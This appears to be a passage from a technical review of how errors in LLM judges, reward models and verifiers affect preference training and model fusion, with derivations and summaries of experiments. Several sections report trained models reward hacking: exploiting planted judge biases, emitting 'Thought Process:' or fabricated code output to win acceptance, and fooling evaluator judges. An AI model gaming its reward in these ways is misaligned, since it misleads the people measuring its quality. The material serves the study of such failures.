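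This dependence reduces the benefit of adding a second verifier. In the earlier example, each verifier had an error rate of 10%, and 2% of answers were correct. Requiring both to accept raised precision from 16% to 62% when their errors were independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, as Kohli's judges did on average, both verifiers accept 4.5% of the incorrect answers instead of 1%, and precision rises only to 28%.

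### Judges related to the sources

Shared errors matter even more when the judge shares them with a model whose answers it scores. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers in place of the answer key and graded the other models against them. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It often overrated models from its own company the most. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. In feedback fusion, such a judge would reject the answers that make a stronger source worth including. A judge that reads the source's reasoning might do better than this set-up suggests, because the reasoning could reveal the judge's own mistake.

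Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that a similar bias can pass through training data: judges favoured student models trained on data written by a model related to the judge. The bias was stronger for smaller students and on subjective questions, where no program can check the verdict. In fusion, a judge related to one source could steer the target towards that source's style during training, and a related judge could then reward the same style during evaluation. Several of the conversational gains in the fusion papers rest on GPT-4's verdicts, so bias in evaluation is a real concern for any target that learned from GPT-4 or its close relatives.

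This bias can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary preference for some style. Arif, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *The Fellowship of the LLMs*, had six models compare answers by GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, a model fine-tuned on conversations with GPT models. GPT-4o chose Vicuna more often than people did, and the researchers suggest this was because Vicuna's answers resemble GPT's. But two Llama models favoured Vicuna even more strongly, while two Gemma models showed almost no bias. Vicuna was built on an earlier Llama model, so GPT-4o and the Llama models could have favoured it for its resemblance to their own families, or because they share a preference for some feature of its answers. The dataset also had only 80 examples.

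Arif and colleagues also tested whether a jury of models should replace a single judge when building preference data. They tried every combination of two to six models and measured each jury's agreement with human preferences using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| | FairEval | PandaLM | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge on each dataset | 0.389 | 0.688 | 0.410 |
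| Best jury on each dataset | 0.428 | 0.673 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.327 | 0.688 | 0.410 |
| The jury that was best on FairEval | 0.428 | 0.604 | 0.395 |
| The jury that was best on MT-Bench | 0.273 | 0.636 | 0.429 |

The best jury beat the best judge on two of the three datasets. But the best jury was picked from 57 possible juries and the best judge from only six, so the jury's score was more likely to be high by luck. Each of the two winning juries did worse than GPT-4o on at least one of the other two datasets. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o alone was more consistent.

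Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and identify their shared errors, and to choose the voting method before applying it to new data. A few hundred examples can reveal a serious overlap in errors. If two judges each err 10% of the time, 200 examples should include about two shared errors when their errors are independent, nine when the correlation is 0.39, and 20 when one judge repeats the other.

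## How errors in rewards and labels reach the target model

Some labels will be wrong no matter how many judges a developer combines, and the target model will train on those labels as if they were right. The harm depends heavily on which labels are wrong, as well as how many. Random errors mostly weaken the training signal, but errors that consistently favor answers with some feature teach the target to produce that feature.

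### Random label noise

Suppose a careful rater would prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and some fault then flips 20% of the labels, whatever the answers contain. A now wins with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For a flip rate $\varepsilon$ and a true preference $p$, the observed preference $\tilde p$ satisfies

$$\tilde p-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

The better answer keeps its lead as long as the flip rate is below one half, but the lead shrinks. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, DPO fits a margin equal to the logarithm of the odds, which falls from log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. If $\beta$ is 0.5, clean labels would multiply the reference model's odds of writing A rather than B by 81, and noisy labels by only 8. The same noise removes a larger share of the margin when the preference is clearer, about 40% when the true preference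 is 0.60 and about 70% when it is 0.99.

The DPO gradient shows how a minority of flipped labels can outweigh the correct ones. Suppose A is always better and the target already prefers it by a margin of 2.2. A correctly labelled pair then has a gradient weight of $\sigma(-2.2)$, or 0.10, while a flipped pair has a weight of 0.90. If 20% of labels are flipped, the flipped pairs have a total weight of 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18, and the correct pairs 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08. The two totals are equal at a margin of 1.39, so training would reduce the target's margin to that level.

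Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of wrong preference labels. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and corrupted a chosen share of its preferences. They then used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter target model to summarise Reddit posts or reply in conversations. The target wrote all the answers. Its win rate was the share of prompts on which the uncorrupted reward model scored its answer above the one from its starting version.

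Below 30% noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise but was harmful at 50%. Reward models in the earlier work that Gao and colleagues list disagreed with the reference preferences on 21% to 37% of pairs, so these noise rates are realistic.

Gao and colleagues also tried flipping the labels of close comparisons more often than those of clear ones, and adding Gaussian noise to the scores. At equal noise rates, all three types of noise did similar harm, and they conclude that the rate matters rather than the type. That conclusion covers only the types they tried, none of which depended on a feature such as length.

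*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used a stricter comparison than earlier studies, testing models trained with DPO on partly flipped labels against one trained with DPO on clean labels. A win rate of 50% would mean the flips did no harm. The win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30%, according to a single reward model. This is consistent with the earlier results, because a target model can lose to its counterpart trained on clean labels and still be better than it was before training. *CompassDPO* (2026) also found plain DPO highly sensitive to random flips in safety data, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that DPO deteriorated quickly when the chance of a flip depended on the pair. All three papers propose replacements for DPO, so their tests may show it at its weakest.

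### Systematic error

Random errors cancel out as data accumulate, but systematic errors do not. Suppose a judge is biased towards long answers and, on questions with a short correct answer, picks a longer wrong answer 70% of the time. DPO then fits a margin of 0.85 in favour of the wrong answer. The table shows the chance that most labels on similar pairs favour the better answer, both for this judge and for one that makes random errors on 30% of pairs.

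| Labels on similar pairs | Random errors on 30% of pairs | Systematic errors on 70% of these pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% |
| 101 | More than 99.9% | Less than 0.1% |

With more data, the target model almost certainly learns the right preference from the first judge and the wrong one from the second. The second judge's overall accuracy could still look good. If such questions make up 10% of the dataset and the judge is right 95% of the time elsewhere, its overall accuracy is 88.5%. Adding judges helps only if most of them don't share the preference for longer answers, which is doubtful because judges in real panels make correlated errors.

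The target may also take the feature further than the judge's preferences called for, as the model in the delta learning experiment did when it learned to put a heading on nearly every word.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty verifiers and the training that uses them. In one study, researchers planted eight biases in a judge and trained a model on its verdicts. The model learned to exploit six of the biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, and took longer to exploit those that were less related to the task. In another study, researchers trained a model against a reward model that scores each step of reasoning. The model's reward rose, but 43% of the gain disappeared when the researchers rephrased its answers. Rephrasing should not change the logic, so much of the gain probably came from wording that the reward model scored highly.

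### Choosing the highest score

Picking the highest-scoring of many answers adds another kind of error, even when the reward model has no bias on average. The chosen answer is likely to be good, but the reward model is also likely to have overrated it.

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality $q$ plus an independent error $e$, and both follow a bell curve around zero with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. The expected error of an answer with score $s$ is

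$$\mathbb{E}[e\mid s]=s\,\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

If the variances are equal, half of the amount by which a score exceeds the average is, on average, error. With both variances set to 1, the top answer has an expected error of about 0.8 among 5 candidates and about 1.6 among 50. In WRPO, Yang and colleagues gave ArmoRM 5 candidates with one source and 50 with ten. Under these assumptions, going from one source to ten roughly doubles both the top answer's expected quality and its expected error, so the developer can expect a better answer, but also a score that overstates its quality by more.

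Selection also makes the label more reliable. The scorer in this example correctly orders two randomly chosen answers 75% of the time, and the answers it scores highest and lowest out of five about 92% of the time. This is a good reason to pair extremes, even though the reward model overrates the preferred answer and underrates the dispreferred one.

Training on a reward model's scores works less well if its errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. For example, suppose the reward model scores 99% of answers correctly but adds 10 points to a random 1%, enough to rank each of them above every answer without the bonus.

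| Candidates | Bell-curve errors: winner's expected quality | Rare large errors: winner's expected quality | Rare large errors: chance that the winner has the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 1.11 | 5% |
| 25 | 1.39 | 1.54 | 22% |
| 50 | 1.59 | 1.42 | 39% |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.09 | 63% |
| 200 | 1.94 | 0.83 | 87% |

When the reward model's errors follow a bell curve, the top-scoring answer gets better with each increase in the number of candidates. When the errors are rare but large, its quality peaks at about 25 candidates and then falls, because the top-scoring answer is increasingly likely to be one that the reward model greatly overrates. The reward model with rare errors is far more accurate on a typical answer, so an ordinary accuracy test would favour it.

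ArmoRM's real errors need not resemble either example. WRPO's results on AlpacaEval-2 kept rising up to 50 candidates, which suggests that rare large errors did not dominate there, unless the benchmark's judge has the same biases as ArmoRM. The 50 candidates came from only ten models, five from each. If ArmoRM's errors are mostly extra reward for a source's style, all five answers from a source have nearly the same error, and adding sources increases the winner's error more than adding answers from one source would.

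### Optimising against a score

Selection is affected only by reward or label errors on answers that some model has already written. Reinforcement learning changes what the target model writes, so the target can learn to write answers that no source model would have produced. The measured reward may then keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation.

The optimal model from the DPO derivation multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so errors in the reward $r$ can change how often the model gives each answer. Suppose answers vary in length $\ell$, scaled so that the reference model's lengths follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model rewards length alone, with $r=\ell$, but true quality is $\ell-\ell^2/4$, which rises with length up to a point and then falls. The optimal model's answers have an average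 length of $m=1/\beta$, and the variance remains 1. Average quality changes by $m-m^2/4$, and the KL divergence from the reference model is $m^2/2$.

| $\beta$ | Average measured reward | Change in true quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | +1.00 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −15 | 50 |

Near the target model's starting point, the reward model gives the correct direction of improvement, so a little optimisation helps. A weaker KL penalty lets the target move to response lengths where the reward model's scores are badly wrong. The measured reward does not show when further optimisation starts to make the target worse.

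Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, credit Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) with deriving scaling laws for this problem in RLHF. Several newer experiments in Gupta and Joshi's review found it with language-model judges and reward models:

- A weak judge checked medical answers against a list of criteria. Early in training, 39% of the criteria that it newly credited to the target were not actually met. Later, 65% were not.
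- A strong judge in the same study showed no such trend. But judges who did not see the criteria still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts, so the criteria themselves were a poor description of a good answer.
- A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained against a process reward model fell from 71% to 31% on the GSM8K mathematics problems.
- Models trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to fool a separate judge that the researchers had treated as the truth. One reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2.

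The last result is the most worrying for feedback fusion, because some of the main evidence for WRPO and FuseChat-3.0 comes from an earlier version of Arena-Hard. The result does not show that those projects fooled their evaluators, since they trained on a fixed set of pairs instead of querying a judge throughout training.

DPO doesn't use a reward model's scores during training, but errors in rewards can still affect it. It increases the margin between internal rewards, and that margin can also diverge from quality, as it did on WRPO's mixed pairs.

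### How verifier errors change the learning signal

A verifier that gives only a pass or a fail seems safer, and for one type of error it is. As before, $t$ and $f$ are its true-positive and false-positive rates. Let $r$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (a different group from the model-fusion survey's), prove that if the errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, the expected reward is

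$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r]=f+(t-f)\,r.$$

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 to correct answers with probability $t$ and to incorrect answers with probability $f$, and otherwise gives 0. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the group of answers, which removes the constant $f$ that all answers share in expectation. The expected difference in reward between a correct and an incorrect answer shrinks from 1 to $t-f$, which statisticians call Youden's index, or $J$. With $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, the signal still favors correct answers and is 80% as strong as it would be without verifier errors. If $f$ exceeds $t$, the signal favors incorrect answers.

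Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested this on Python programming problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, flipped the test results at chosen rates, and averaged five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | $J$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
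| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved whenever $J$ was positive, barely changed when $J$ was zero, and collapsed when $J$ was slightly negative. Rad and colleagues argue that noise affects only how fast the model learns, and that every verifier with a positive $J$ would eventually lead to the same accuracy. Their theory implies this, but their runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the scores still differed. They also trained without a KL penalty. With one, their equations predict a lower final accuracy for a noisier verifier, because the reward signal is weaker while the pull towards the reference model is the same.

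False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same $J$. The paper's explanation concerns the last stage of training and predicts the opposite. A better explanation is that GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which makes the average reward gap between correct and incorrect answers $J/\sqrt{a(1-a)}$, where $a$ is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. At the starting accuracy, the gap is about 1.6 for the verifier with only false negatives and 0.7 for the one with only false positives. An accepted answer scores far above the group average when few are accepted, but a correct answer scores only slightly above it when the verifier also accepts most of the wrong ones. With groups of eight, as in the experiment, the difference is smaller but has the same direction.

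A positive $J$ no longer guarantees progress when errors depend on more than correctness. Cai and colleagues built a verifier that accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, so $J$ was either 0.75 or 0.35. Training with this verifier lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3 to 17.6.

They also compared a real rule-based checker with a language-model judge as the source of rewards. The table gives averages over the same six benchmarks.

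| Target | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 |

The rule-based checker, which rarely accepts a wrong answer, gave better results than the judge with all four target models. Training with the judge made Llama perform worse than it had before training.

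### False positives that a target can learn to cause

A verifier with a low false-positive rate can still mislead training. Suppose a target answers 20% of questions correctly, and the verifier's only error is to accept every answer containing a certain word. The word appears in 5% of correct and incorrect answers alike. The false-positive rate is then 5% and $J$ is 0.95, so the verifier looks nearly perfect. But an answer with the word always gets a reward of 1, while an answer without it gets 0.2 on average. Training therefore makes the word more common, which raises the false-positive rate. Once every answer contains the word, all rewards are equal, $J$ is zero and the target learns nothing more.

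Egashira and colleagues tested verifier errors by training Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on simple sums of decimal numbers, where a program can always compute the right answer. Both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with an error-free verifier. Random errors mostly slowed their learning. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", their accuracy plateaued at a lower level, and when it accepted any answer containing "python", their accuracy fell close to zero.

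The two words had such different effects because each belongs to a way of answering. With "Certainly", the target opened politely and then did the arithmetic, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote out code and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this link by the conditional advantage,

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers containing the trigger $t$, and $A^*$ is the advantage each answer would have under a perfect verifier. They repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative one died out, because the correct part of the reward discouraged them before the target could learn to use them.

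When the verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, the target model's performance plateaued. When the researchers made the verifier stricter, so that it accepted errors on only one side, the target did worse because training now rewarded errors in only that direction. The starting error rate did not predict either result.

Even extreme false negatives did less harm. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned arithmetic, but later than usual.

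*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that real judges also have triggers, often accepting an answer that consists only of a colon or a phrase such as "Thought process:". Gupta and Joshi cite the paper for average false-positive rates of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Cai and colleagues cite it for rates of 35% to 66.8% but attribute them to GPT-4o, so the figure for that judge is uncertain. When a model was trained against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs became "Thought Process:". In another study in the review, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, and most of the wrongly accepted answers were empty.

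Many false positives do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined a set of programming tests that accidentally accepts some wrong code. Gupta and Joshi report that these gaps raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. The false positives did not become more common over 800 training steps. Each gap was specific to one task, so the target model had no general trick to learn.

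Fusion methods that train on fixed pairs are less exposed to triggers than reinforcement learning. The source models were not being optimised to score well on the reward model when they wrote their answers, so a trigger enters the data only if it appears in their ordinary writing. But if one does appear, choosing the best of 50 answers makes it more likely to end up in the preferred answer. In InfiFPO, clipping then prevents a source model that recognises the bad answer from reducing the pair's weight.

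### Gains from random rewards

A target can also improve when the rewards contain no information, so it is hard to judge a verifier by the target's results. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have a $J$ of zero, so the theory predicts no improvement.

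The effect depended on the base model. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Researchers have offered three explanations:

- GRPO limits the size of each update by clipping, and Shao and colleagues argue that this favours whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, which happens to work well in mathematics.
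- Qwen may have seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a newly written benchmark, only correct rewards gave steady gains.
- A third group argues that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that the strength of the starting model explains the gains, which they also found outside the Qwen family.

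The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so they do not settle the matter. They agree, however, that a model that already has the right tendencies can improve for reasons unrelated to the feedback. A rise on an old mathematics benchmark is thus weak evidence that a Qwen target learned from good labels. This problem is widespread because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used Qwen. Cai and colleagues' results with Llama are therefore more informative, even though the gains are smaller.

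### When imperfect labels are good enough

Several experiments found surprisingly little harm from bad labels. In one by Lv and colleagues (2025), described in the review, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 4.8% to 72.0% with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, and to 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used a more realistic kind of error, replacing some correct answers in the training data with the target's most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, results stayed close to those with clean labels for most of the seven combinations of model and subject. Qwen tolerated up to 70% wrong labels in mathematics and science. On graph problems, both Qwen and Llama did worse when 50% of the labels were wrong.

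*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about a similar kind of error. One difference is that its researchers checked the supposedly wrong labels and found that 16.4% were correct. With the remaining labels, Gupta and Joshi report a loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise and 9.8 points when every label was wrong, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. The disagreement is smaller than the title suggests, since both papers found only modest losses at low noise.

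Errors in an answer key also do less damage than their rate suggests. Another study in the review used the target's most common answer as the key. The key was right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were right at the start of training, because most wrong answers don't match a wrong key and so correctly receive no reward. In a preference pair, a wrong label always pushes the target towards the worse answer, so developers can't assume that DPO will tolerate the noise rates in these experiments.

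Other studies give a rough idea of how accurate a judge needs to be in practice. In one, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the target worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But the delta learning experiments got good results by always preferring the larger model's answer, even though GPT-4o agreed with only about 80% of those labels. The accuracy a judge needs therefore depends on which labels it gets wrong and how the target is trained.

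Imperfect labels are most likely to suffice under four conditions. They must be right more often than not on every type of prompt, because a judge with good average accuracy can still be usually wrong on one type. The errors must not correlate with a feature that the target can easily learn to produce. The target must already write a good answer some of the time or, in fusion, receive one from a source. Finally, the developer needs enough data or training steps to make up for the weaker signal, and a KL penalty weak enough to let the target's behavior change. A program that checks mathematics answers can come close to meeting the first two conditions. Both are much harder to verify in open-ended conversation, where the largest gains from fusion methods have been reported, because there is no answer key for checking the reward model.

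## Measuring reward quality and training despite errors

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it gives the better answer the higher score. Accuracy is a sensible first check, but it is a much better predictor of how well the reward model picks answers than of how much a target model will improve when trained on its scores.

### What RewardBench 2 measures

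*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them real user queries that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. For most prompts, the reward model scores one correct answer and three incorrect ones, and it gets credit only if the correct answer scores highest, so random guessing would give 25%. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth category, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model scores every right answer to these questions above every wrong one and gives the right ones similar scores.

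The benchmark's own labels depend partly on model judgement. Two language models labelled the answers to the 475 factual prompts, and the researchers kept only the labels on which both agreed. If a reward model shares a mistake with both models, the benchmark counts that mistake as correct.

Malik and colleagues then tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is in best-of-N selection, where a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt, all written by a partly trained Tülu 3 model. The chosen answers' average quality over seven benchmarks had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

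RewardBench 2 scores were much more weakly linked to results in reinforcement learning. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu 3 model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before training, and DPO on similar data raised its average to 60.3. Well-matched reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought it to about the DPO level. But the results were significantly worse when the reward model had learned from different prompts or was built on a different model from the target. Even a reward model built on Llama-3.1-Instruct, which has the same base model as Tülu 3, was a poor match.

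Other experiments show the same gap. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three types of reward model did about equally well at best-of-N selection, but PPO training with two of them quickly made the target worse.

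This is fairly encouraging for WRPO, FuseChat-3.0 and FuseRL, which mainly use a reward model to choose among finished answers. However, one model wrote all the candidates in the best-of-N test, so a reward model that favours one source's style could still score well.

### Why training can be slow with an accurate reward model

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. The researchers measure this by reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the answers that the target writes:

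$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)^2\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the target's average reward for the prompt.

The connection to learning speed is easy to see in a simplified target with one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each possible answer, which a softmax turns into probabilities. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big).$$

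Squaring these terms and adding them up gives $\sum_y\pi(y)^2(r(y)-\bar r)^2$. Since no probability exceeds 1, this sum is at most the reward variance, $\sum_y\pi(y)(r(y)-\bar r)^2$, so the gradient is tiny when the variance is tiny.

For example, suppose a target writes a good answer and a bad one equally often. One reward model scores them 0.8 and 0.2, and another 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly, but the first produces a gradient 30 times larger. Razin and colleagues prove for a much broader class of language models that, as the variance of the reward shrinks, the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time tenfold.

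Multiplying every score by 30 would fix the problem in the example, so the researchers put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Low variance then means the reward model separates answers the target rarely writes but gives similar scores to the ones it usually writes. The variance therefore depends on the target as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one target may be a poor choice for another.

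To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B by reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback prompts. They used ArmoRM's scores as a proxy for true quality. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the answers came from the target and how many from UltraFeedback. They built a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows ArmoRM itself, the compressed version and three of the five trained reward models.

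| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the target's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the target's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version ranks every pair correctly, but it improved the target more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the trained reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, the true reward under the trained reward models levelled off sooner and could fall.

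After one epoch, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, including one designed to be accurate but slow, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful. High variance alone is not enough. Of four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every target tested, and training with it raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

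The argument applies to reinforcement learning on scores. DPO uses only the order of each pair, so a reward model with compressed scores would produce the same training data.

### Errors that matter and errors that don't

Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that some mistakes do no harm and others speed up learning. Suppose a target writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. By the gradient formula above, the upward push is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the excellent answer and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre one. Training would first make the mediocre answer dominant, and the target could stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the pushes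 become 0.020 and −0.006, and the target moves straight towards the excellent answer.

The same reasoning applies to verifiers that give partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints that a program can check, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, giving half a point for each could teach it only the easier one, whereas it could learn both if it got a point only for satisfying them together. But in other cases partial credit worked and the stricter rule failed, so developers have to try both scoring rules.

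The researchers also proposed a modified accuracy that ignores a ranking mistake if the reward model scores every dispreferred answer below the average score of the target's answers. They compared 13 reward models on four small targets. The new measure usually predicted the results of reinforcement learning better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. For now, the most reliable way to choose a reward model for reinforcement learning is to run a short training trial with the actual target. This takes more compute than a benchmark and still requires trustworthy labels to judge the result.

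### Why fusion results can flatter the reward model

Experiments by Razin's and Shang's groups both treat ArmoRM's scores as the truth, so they cannot reveal ArmoRM's own biases. ArmoRM also scored the conversational answers for FuseChat-3.0. Its Llama-3.1-8B target model gained 37.1 points on AlpacaEval-2, which a GPT-4 model judges, but an average of only 6.8 points across 14 benchmarks.

One explanation is that ArmoRM and the GPT-4 judge have similar biases. If both favour a confident tone or neat headings, a target model trained on ArmoRM's choices will win more comparisons without becoming more helpful. AlpacaEval-2 corrects for length, but not for these features.

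The other explanation is that the target really got better at conversation. About three quarters of the preference pairs (48,545 of 64,128) were conversational, so conversation should have improved the most. Both explanations would produce large gains on AlpacaEval-2 and small ones elsewhere, so we can't tell from the pattern of scores which is right, and most likely both are partly right.

A blind comparison by people would help separate real gains from GPT-4's own preferences. Raters would compare the target model's answers to new prompts before and after fusion, without knowing which was which, and a GPT-4 model would judge the same pairs. If people and GPT-4 both chose the fused model 80% of the time, the gain would probably be real. If GPT-4 chose it 80% of the time but people chose it only 52%, most of the apparent gain would come from GPT-4's preferences. Detecting a true preference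 of 55% would take about 800 comparisons.

People also like confident prose, so raters would need to check facts, and some comparisons should use answers matched for length and formatting. Training a second copy of the target model on labels from an unrelated reward model would also help. If each copy won mainly under judges similar to its own reward model, the better explanation would be that the judges and reward models share preferences. Yang and colleagues report neither test for FuseChat-3.0.

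### Correcting for random label errors

If the developer knows how often labels are wrong, the loss can take this into account. Let $\varepsilon$ be the flip rate, $\mathcal L$ the DPO loss for a pair as labelled, and $\mathcal L'$ the loss with the label reversed. Conservative DPO trains on a weighted average of the two, $(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal L+\varepsilon\mathcal L'$. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term and rescale:

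$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal L-\varepsilon\,\mathcal L'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

To see why this works, write $\mathcal L_{\text{true}}$ for the loss under the correct label and $\mathcal L_{\text{false}}$ for the loss under the wrong one. The observed label is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so the average numerator is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal L_{\text{true}}-\varepsilon\mathcal L_{\text{false}}\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal L_{\text{false}}-\varepsilon\mathcal L_{\text{true}}\big]=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\mathcal L_{\text{true}}.$$

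The terms with the wrong label cancel, and dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ leaves the loss that clean labels would have given, but only on average and only if every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being flipped.

Two invented cases show what happens when that assumption is true and when it is false. In both, answer A is always better than answer B. In the first, 20% of labels are flipped at random. The second uses the judge from the earlier example, which favors long answers. It is 88.5% accurate overall but only 30% accurate on questions with a short correct answer, and the developer sets $\varepsilon$ to its overall error rate of 11.5%. The table shows the probability of preferring A that each loss fits. The correct value is 1.

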